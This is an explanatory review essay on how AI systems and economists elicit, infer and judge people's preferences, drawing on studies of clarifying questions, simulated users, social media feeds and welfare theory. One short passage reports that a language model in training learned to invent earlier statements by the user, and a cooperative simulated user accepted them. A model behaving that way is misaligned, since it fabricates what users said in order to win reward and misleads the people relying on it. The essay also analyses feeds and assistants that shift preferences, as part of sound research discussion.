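| Average per photograph | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
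| Improvement in the description (1 is a perfect match) | 0.018 | 0.035 |

People answered fewer questions but wrote longer replies, and the final descriptions improved about twice as much, though the gain was still small on this scale. Practice with simulated users can therefore carry over to real ones. However, the participants could look up any answer in the photograph in front of them, while someone who wants a poster for her café has no finished poster to consult.

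### When is a question worth the interruption?

Questions take time, and a language model can often guess what people want. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) use a simple mathematical model to work out how many questions to ask. Suppose a planner has to settle ten details of a holiday, such as the hotel and the restaurants. Half of travellers generally like luxury and half generally like to save money, but on each detail a traveller has a 10 percent chance of going against her general preference. Suppose also that the effort of answering a question cancels out the value of getting that detail right. Her benefit is then the number of details that the planner guesses correctly without asking.

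If the planner asks nothing, it guesses five details right on average. If it asks about one and assumes the rest match, each of the other nine guesses is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, for an average of 7.4 correct guesses. One question is best, because a second doesn't improve the average accuracy here and leaves only eight details to guess, for an average of 6.6.

Now suppose that nine in ten travellers like luxury. The table shows how many details the planner guesses correctly for each type.

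| | Luxury travellers | Budget travellers | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing and assume luxury | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Ask one question and match the answer | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Asking no questions gives the best average result but serves budget travellers very badly. A company that cares only about average satisfaction will therefore ask too few questions for people with unusual tastes. Park and colleagues found a similar conflict when they replayed 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with no live users. When they subtracted 0.3 of a correct guess for each question, asking four questions gave the best average result. When they gave much more weight to the people with the worst results, it was best to ask about all ten kinds.

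The planner's guesses depend on knowing which preferences tend to occur together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from the complete profiles of earlier users. After each answer from a new user, the program uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of all her other preferences, then chooses the next question to reduce its uncertainty about them. If she dislikes a conversational tone, for example, it may skip humour and ask whether she wants formal definitions.

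They scored the results on a scale where 0 is a response written with no knowledge of the user and 100 is one written with full knowledge. After five questions, their program averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a language model that had learned by trial and error to ask questions. But asking nothing and assuming that everyone had average preferences scored about 75.5, so the questions and the inferences from them added only about five points. All the users were simulated, and the program could ask only about a fixed list of 15 criteria for each task, so it lacked the main advantage of free-form conversation.

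Asking users questions can also make a model's responses worse. Bose and colleagues cite a test of leading models in which 29 percent of attempts to find out what users wanted led to responses that suited those users less well than a generic one.

### Making vague words precise

People often know which word describes what they want but not what they mean by it. A teacher who prefers "original" essays might be thinking of the ideas, the style or the structure. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls a description soft if it allows many reasonable interpretations. In a study with 62 people, the more ways participants interpreted a description of essays, the softer others tended to rate it, with a correlation of 0.73.

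The program AttriFy has a language model write ten interpretations of a user's description and measures how much they differ. If they differ a lot, it prompts the user to clarify. Otherwise, it writes a small program that scores every essay. For a teacher who wants essays to "take a clear stance", AttriFy might look for a thesis statement in the first paragraph, then prompt the teacher to say whether the writer must keep the same position throughout.

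Thirty-two real people used both AttriFy and an ordinary chatbot that could write the same kind of scoring program. They felt able to express what they meant with either, and their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. For a similar task, 12 would choose AttriFy, 16 would choose the chatbot, and 4 had no preference.

The conversations also did not make descriptions steadily more precise. From one reply to the next, AttriFy's measure of softness rose 46 percent of the time and fell 48 percent of the time. One participant began by asking for strong reasoning, then added that essays should use empirical evidence, cite credible sources and integrate their findings. Each addition gave more detail about what the participant wanted, but also raised new questions about how to measure it.

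Some participants said that the questions made them think harder about what they valued. Another complained that AttriFy got stuck on whether stories should leave loose ends, which the participant didn't care about. A third described "coming up against its fundamental absence of taste". The scoring programs that people made with either tool partly support this complaint, since 63 percent relied on fixed word lists and 38 percent gave a zero to more than half of a sample of essays. Turning a vague preference into an exact rule can lose much of what the person meant, as when students explained their taste in posters by whatever was easiest to describe.

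### What simulated users cannot show

In most of these studies, a simulated user answers from a fixed profile. Montazeralghaem and colleagues use one that replies "I don't know" if the answer isn't in its profile. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can find preferences that already exist, but not of what happens when a person hasn't formed one.

Suppose Ana has never thought about living near a park. If the simulated Ana's profile mentions parks, the model gets credit for finding a preference that was already there. If it doesn't, the simulated Ana answers "I don't know" however the model asks. The real Ana might think about the question, visit a park and decide that she wants to live near one. She might also say yes just because the question made parks sound nice. A fixed profile can't represent either reaction, so the model isn't rewarded for helping her think or penalized for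 steering her answer. The order of the questions can't affect the simulated Ana's preferences either, although it often affects those of real people.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more realistic simulated user whose wishes start out vague. The user might begin by asking for a poem about an animal. If the model's draft mentions a dog, the user may realise that it wants the poem to be about a pet, and only then can it discover that it wants a cat. Asking what kind of pet it has in mind doesn't help before it has realised that it wants a pet.

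Showing these users concrete options helped. When the researchers told one untrained model to help users discover what they wanted, it mostly asked questions the users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0 percent. The same instruction led another model to offer options, and its score on a creative writing task rose from 35.2 to 39.0 percent. The researchers then trained models on simulated conversations and had 75 real people try the result on writing tasks. People were more satisfied with it than with the comparison models and finished sooner.

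But the simulated user's preference for a cat was also in its profile from the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how users discover preferences, not how they construct them, so a model can never lead the simulated user to want something it wasn't already disposed to want. The study with real people doesn't distinguish the two either, because someone who had been talked into a cat might be just as satisfied as someone who had been disposed to want one.

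Simulated users differ from people in other ways too. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compared three simulators and found that those based on GPT models tended to state each requirement once and rarely revise it. Only the model trained specifically to imitate users added requirements that were not in its instructions. A cooperative simulated user can also reward dishonesty. When Bose and colleagues used one, the language model they were training learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

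A better test would start by finding out which preferences real people have already settled. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI shopping assistants should help people construct preferences as well as eliciting existing ones. In its study, people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. The researchers took only two of the four possible types of response as signs of a settled preference.

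### Wanting things that nobody has seen

Before touchscreen phones existed, hardly anyone could have told an interviewer that they wanted to swipe through their photographs. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Innovating with Generative AI* to argue that interviews and surveys can find only the wants that people can put into words. They recommend watching people struggle with existing products instead. In their view, language models make the problem worse, because a want that nobody has expressed can't be in their training text, and training larger models won't change that.

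This is a good reason not to ask a language model what customers secretly want, but a weaker objection to having it question them. The model can invent an option without knowing whether anyone wants it, and people can then react. De Freitas and colleagues describe a similar case in which experienced car designers looked at computer-generated designs and began to talk about details, such as the front overhang and the slope of the hood, that they had noticed before but never put into words.

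Someone who has seen a picture of a new phone but hasn't used it can only guess how much she would like it. The same is true of a smell or a fabric that she knows only from a description. A conversation can suggest what to build and try out, but it can't replace trying it.

### Do the questions suggest the answers?

De Freitas and colleagues also worry that AI interviewers may shape people's preferences through their vocabulary and the order and framing of their questions. People might come to express preferences that are easier to put into words and closer to the average. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but related evidence shows why it would be hard to rule out. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), a study of how to gather information from design clients, found that people gave clearer answers when an AI system took part. The answers could have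 been clearer because the system helped clients say what they meant or because it supplied the words.

Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's questions had influenced people's preferences by comparing the people it had questioned with those who had written descriptions on their own. In each test case, such as whether a starving person may steal bread, similar shares of the two groups said yes. The researchers concluded that the questions had not changed people's preferences.

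The result is some evidence that GPT-4 did not push everyone in the same direction. But it asked each person different questions, and if it made five people more tolerant of theft and five others less tolerant, the share who said yes might not change. The groups were also small, with about 30 people writing descriptions and 90 answering questions. Chance alone would often produce a gap of ten percentage points on a single test case, which could hide a real effect. Writing down moral views may also change them, so neither group's answers show what people would have said without first being asked about their views.

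Suggestion could even make the predictions look more accurate. Someone who has just told GPT-4 that stealing is always wrong may stick to that when she judges the test cases a few minutes later, even if she had no firm view beforehand. The researchers told participants to follow their intuition when it conflicted with their earlier answers, but couldn't check whether they did.

A stronger test would vary the suggestion at random. One interviewer could begin by asking Ana about parks, and another could begin by asking a similar person about restaurants. If the people first asked about parks still chose greener flats weeks later than those first asked about restaurants, the questions would have created part of the preference. None of the experiments described here did this.

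Designers can at least avoid loaded questions. In the experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), every clarifying question offered two options with a benefit and a downside of each, so neither looked like the obvious answer. But even a balanced question focuses people's attention on the options it offers. If Ana has to choose between a quiet street and a short commute, she may decide that these are what matter and never mention that she wanted a garden.

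## When answers and choices conflict, which should count?

Ana tells an interviewer that she would like to spend her evenings reading, then spends most of them scrolling through her phone. Economists usually trust what people do over what they say, and hypothetical bias is a good reason to. But people sometimes plan to avoid a choice, pay to prevent it, or regret it soon afterwards, which makes it less obvious that the choice shows what they prefer.

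### Fruit next week, chocolate today

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 workers in Amsterdam free snacks to be delivered a week later. The workers chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps. On the day of delivery, the researchers let everyone choose again. About half of the workers had chosen fruit in advance, but around 70 percent of them switched to an unhealthy snack. Only about 5 percent of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

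People may change their minds in this way because they give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 100 points to Ana when she eats it and another 100 later, while an apple is worth 25 when she eats it and 200 later. She counts anything in the future at half its value. A week ahead, the apple is worth (25 + 200) / 2 = 112.5 and the chocolate (100 + 100) / 2 = 100, so she plans to eat the apple. On the day, the apple is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the chocolate, though she has learned nothing new about either.

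Passing appetites affected the advance choices too, which weakens the case for treating those choices as the real preference. Among workers who were due to get their snack just after lunch, 26 percent of those who chose in advance after lunch picked something unhealthy, compared with 44 percent of those who chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. Read and van Leeuwen also suggest that people demand more self-control of their future selves than they are willing to exercise now.

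### Paying for a time limit

The case against trusting a choice is stronger when people will pay to prevent it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment from 2020 in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. Some could also set daily limits, after which the app would block Facebook, Instagram or other distractions. In this group, 89 percent chose to set a limit, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Paying for a limit is also a choice, so people's choices conflict with each other as well as with what they say.

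Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on social media, a 31 percent reduction, if they had no self-control problems. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 percent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The researchers had guided participants in setting limits that matched the amount of use they called ideal, which probably made the limits more effective.

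Even people who overuse a product can benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users.

### When longer visits are worse

Companies that run social media feeds learn what users want mainly from engagement, or how much users click, reply and keep reading. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a simple model to show how this can go wrong even for a company that only wants to make its users happy.

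In the model, Ana has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, there is a probability p that her impulsive side makes her read another without thinking. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to leave. Her reflective side remains interested after each post with probability q, and once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to her. Until then, each post is worth v on average. Reading a post always costs W, the value of what she could have done instead. Then

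average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The term p/(1 − p) is the number of posts she reads after she has had enough. If the benefit would be negative, her reflective side keeps her off the platform. The table shows the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Posts per visit | Benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
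| More interesting | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more tempting | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Most tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees Ana's visits grow from five posts to eight cannot tell from their length whether she is better or worse off. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, her visits get longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping he would take it away, though refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

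The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, so it can't be evidence that they are. It does show that someone who accepts this assumption should not measure success by time spent. In the model, Ana's reflective side decides whether to open the app, so that decision is better evidence of what she wants than how long she stays.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured this conflict on Twitter. For each of 806 American users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

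Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But overall, people liked its selection only slightly more than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, and found them much angrier.

Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's choices. People's considered answers may favour a more one-sided feed. By contrast, in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who arranged their own news feeds saw about as much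 from the other side as in a feed designed for engagement.

Some kinds of engagement are worse evidence of what people want than others. Someone who replies angrily to a post has chosen to engage with it without asking for more like it. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, and found that the algorithm tended to favour posts that conflicted with those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the mismatch showed up in users' replies, which made up only 6.8 percent of their interactions but seemed to influence the algorithm heavily. X's former head of product confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies, and said that giving more weight to friends' posts had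 since greatly reduced the problem.

Stated interests can mislead too, mostly by leaving things out. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), 77 percent of 698 news readers had listed the topic they later clicked on most, but their lists missed much of the variety in what they read. A company that relied only on the lists would have given them a less varied feed than they wanted.

### Counting only consistent choices

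One response to such conflicts is to count only the preferences on which a person's choices agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that x is better for someone than y, roughly, if she never chooses y when x is available. The circumstances of the choice, such as its timing or wording, must make no difference. Suppose Ana ranks three snacks like this:

| When she chooses | Best | Middle | Worst |
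|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | Apple | Chocolate | Crisps |
| On the spot | Chocolate | Crisps | Apple |

She never takes crisps when she could have chocolate, so chocolate is better for her than crisps. But she sometimes takes the apple over the chocolate and sometimes the reverse, so the rule doesn't rank those two, and it doesn't rank the apple and the crisps either. Someone stocking her fridge would learn to leave out the crisps if there is chocolate, but not whether to buy the chocolate or the apple.

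The rule can still be useful when choices vary a lot. Suppose Ana would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. Then buying it for $10 is good for her and buying it for $60 is bad, whichever number she saw. For prices between $16 and $56, the rule doesn't determine whether buying is good for her.

Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends this approach as respecting choice directly, without assumptions about hidden goals that may be impossible to check. The drawback is that new circumstances can only remove rankings, never add them. People often give different answers to the same question, perhaps because of cognitive noise, so a single slip could leave two options unranked.

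Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, and the obvious one is to leave out choices that rest on a mistake. If Ana had taken the chocolate because someone had labelled it as fruit, we could ignore that choice and rank the apple higher. But she knew what she was taking in both rows of the table. To rank the two snacks, we would have to decide whether temptation is a kind of mistake, and we can't tell that from her choices.

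### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Many behavioural economists treat temptation as a mistake. They ask what a person would choose if she had full information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. Critics call this preference purification. It is easy to defend when the mistake is about facts, such as Ana thinking a tin lamp is brass.

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that the method often assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences would emerge without psychological interference. Suppose Ana takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. With perfect information, attention and reasoning, she would know that the display affects what she feels like eating, but she could not work out from any fact or calculation which feeling to follow. She might still want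 whatever is in front, without having made any error. Removing her mistakes would then leave her with a different preference for each display.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (not the economist Jerry Hausman) replied that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner agent. They only have to think that some of Ana's preferences are better evidence than others of what is good for her. This is a fair answer to the charge of bad psychology. But economists must then explain why one preference is better evidence than another, and if they say it is because fruit is healthier, they are relying on their own view of what is good for Ana.

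An analyst could instead appeal to what Ana would want after calm reflection. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that she might reject this standard too. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in emotional moments, and would not want a calmer version of themselves to decide whom they marry. An analyst can ask Ana which of her conflicting preferences she wants to count. Her answer is useful evidence and reflects her judgment more than the analyst's, but she might answer differently when she is hungry.

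### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden argues, in a 2004 article and his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if they want different things at different times. On this view, a cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit serves Ana well, and nobody has to decide which she truly prefers. A social network could likewise let people switch between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, as Twitter did.

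This standard works even for people whose preferences are unformed or incomplete, but it is harder to apply to those who paid for time limits on their phones. Sugden could treat a time limit as one more thing that people should be free to buy, but the limit gives Ana an opportunity in the morning by taking one away in the evening, and a rule in favour of more opportunity doesn't determine which matters more.

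The standard also leaves some practical decisions open. The cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and the social network has to pick a feed for people who never change the settings. A doctor whose patient asks "What would you do?" can't answer by offering her more treatments. Sugden's argument is more convincing as advice to governments and markets than as advice to someone who has to choose or recommend on another person's behalf.

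### Opposite goals, same behaviour

In 2018, the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone, however much of it we observe, can never separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes. What she does depends both on her goals and on how she turns them into actions, which the researchers call her planner. Many different pairs of goals and planners produce exactly the same actions. If Ana has tea instead of coffee every morning, she may prefer tea and choose accordingly, or she may prefer coffee and consistently choose the wrong drink.

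| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and acts on it | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value |
| She dislikes tea but always does what she likes least | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Takes tea out of habit |

All three explanations predict tea tomorrow and every day after that, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. The same ambiguity arises for any behaviour, because the option with the highest value of u always has the lowest value of −u. Asking her doesn't help either, because saying "I like tea" is also something she does, and a person who always acted against her preferences would say the opposite of what she felt.

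Armstrong and Mindermann showed that favouring simpler explanations is not enough to rule out the strange ones, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes. The second explanation only reverses the signs and the rule, so it is hardly more complicated than the first.

We reject the explanation that Ana hates tea because of what we already assume about people, and for tea the assumption is safe. The result matters more when both explanations are believable. If Ana scrolls for 90 minutes a day, she may want 90 minutes, or she may want 60 and be overshooting by half. Her time limit could show that she wants 60, or it could come from guilt that she would be better off without. When Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, they assume that what people would choose in advance is the right standard.

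Inferring preferences is therefore possible, but it requires some assumption about what counts as a mistake. Franklin, Armstrong and colleagues call such assumptions normative, meaning they are about how people ought to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend a promising one, that people make fairly good use of their limited time and attention. This rules out the possibility that Ana always does what she likes least. It helps less with the scrolling, since she could be making good use of her attention either way.

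### Decisions that change the person who makes them

Sometimes the conflict is between what a person prefers before an experience and what she prefers because of it. The philosopher L. A. Paul discussed such cases in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Her main example is having a first child. Paul argues that nobody can know what it will be like for her until she does it, so she can't judge its value by imagining it. Having the child may also change what she cares about most. Suppose Ana would value the two possible lives like this:

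| | Value to Ana now | Value to Ana after making this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Having a child | 3 | 9 |
| Not having a child | 7 | 7 |

Suppose a woman doesn't want a child, but if she has one, she will be glad and will think her earlier self was wrong. Asking her again in ten years won't show which answer was right, because she will probably approve of whatever she did. Researchers who judge a decision by whether people are satisfied with it later face the same problem.

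The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that decision theory can handle both difficulties. If Ana doesn't know how she would feel, she can estimate it from the reports of parents similar to her, as she would with any other uncertainty. In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that she should then take a weighted average of the values of her different selves. If her later self gets a weight of w, having a child is worth 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w, and not having one is worth 7, so she should have the child if w is more than two thirds.

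The calculation clarifies the disagreement, but Ana still has to decide what w should be. It also assumes that the 9 she would give as a parent and the 7 she gives now are on the same scale. Paul objects that someone who relies on other people's reports is deciding about her own life as she would about a stranger's. Paul suggests that Ana ask herself whether she wants to find out who she would become. She can answer that now, though two people with the same hopes for their lives might answer differently.

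### Preferences as evidence of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to start by looking for the right preference. They believe people build preferences out of values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone values and not the final standard. Suppose Ana prefers a flat on Hill Road because her mother lives nearby. If her mother moves away, a friend who knows that Ana values being close to her family will stop recommending the flat, but a program that has recorded only her ranking will keep recommending it.

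This view also explains why some rankings have gaps. Ana may value both her family and her independence without having decided how much of one she would give up for the other. On this account, asking her to choose a flat makes her work out that trade-off for the first time.

But values are no easier to elicit than preferences. Ana has to put them into words, and people often give reasons that don't match their tastes, as the students did when they explained why they liked a poster. Values are also too general to settle most decisions. We can know that Ana cares about her family without knowing whether she would accept a 40-minute commute to live near them. The view could also give others an excuse to overrule her, by claiming to know that she doesn't really value what she asks for.

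Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a partial answer for AI systems. They argue that an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on, rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. Such standards could forbid an assistant from overruling Ana just because it thinks it knows better. But people may not agree on them, and even if they do, the assistant still has to find out what Ana wants for dinner.

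### Which influences are acceptable?

If preferences can change, a feed or an assistant may satisfy people by changing what they want. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave American users an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's political opinions more conservative. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the effect persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from switching off the algorithm, so the influence may depend on the platform.

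Parents, teachers and friends change people's preferences too, so influence can't be wrong in itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose five limits for AI systems:

- they should not set a person's immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values;
- she should approve of the result when she looks back on it;
- they should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with what would have happened otherwise;
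- they should not make her factual beliefs less accurate;
- when they are unsure what she wants, they should keep her options open.

A system could easily satisfy some of these limits in the wrong way. It could end the conflict between Ana's wants and her goals by talking her out of her goals. If the manipulation succeeds, she may approve of it, because she will judge it by the preferences she has by then. A feed that showed only true stories could still slowly turn a keen reader into someone who cared only about celebrity gossip, and she might be quite content with the change.

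The limit on how far preferences may shift is a better safeguard here, because it doesn't depend on Ana's later approval. Suppose that after a year with a chronological feed she would want 20 percent of her news to be about politics, and after a year with an algorithmic feed she would want 35 percent. The algorithm's influence is then 15 percentage points, which a regulator could compare with a maximum. But the result depends on the choice of baseline. Milli and colleagues note that the algorithm's past recommendations also affect whom people follow, so a chronological feed is not neutral. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline when their preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Someone who wants to stop gambling, for example, may want a large and rapid change.

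Kanwal and Tran attribute a stricter rule to Micah Carroll and colleagues. It would allow a system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences she might have. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it requires unanimity, and it would often prevent the system from acting. It could forbid a teacher from getting a bored pupil interested in music if the pupil would now rather be left alone.

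Franklin and colleagues suggest also asking people how they want their preferences to change. Ana might welcome a feed that gets her interested in science but refuse one that changes her interests without her noticing. Asking her gives her some control over how her preferences change, even if she can't foresee the result. But a refusal is hard to interpret if she has never experienced what she is turning down, because she might have been glad of the change afterwards.
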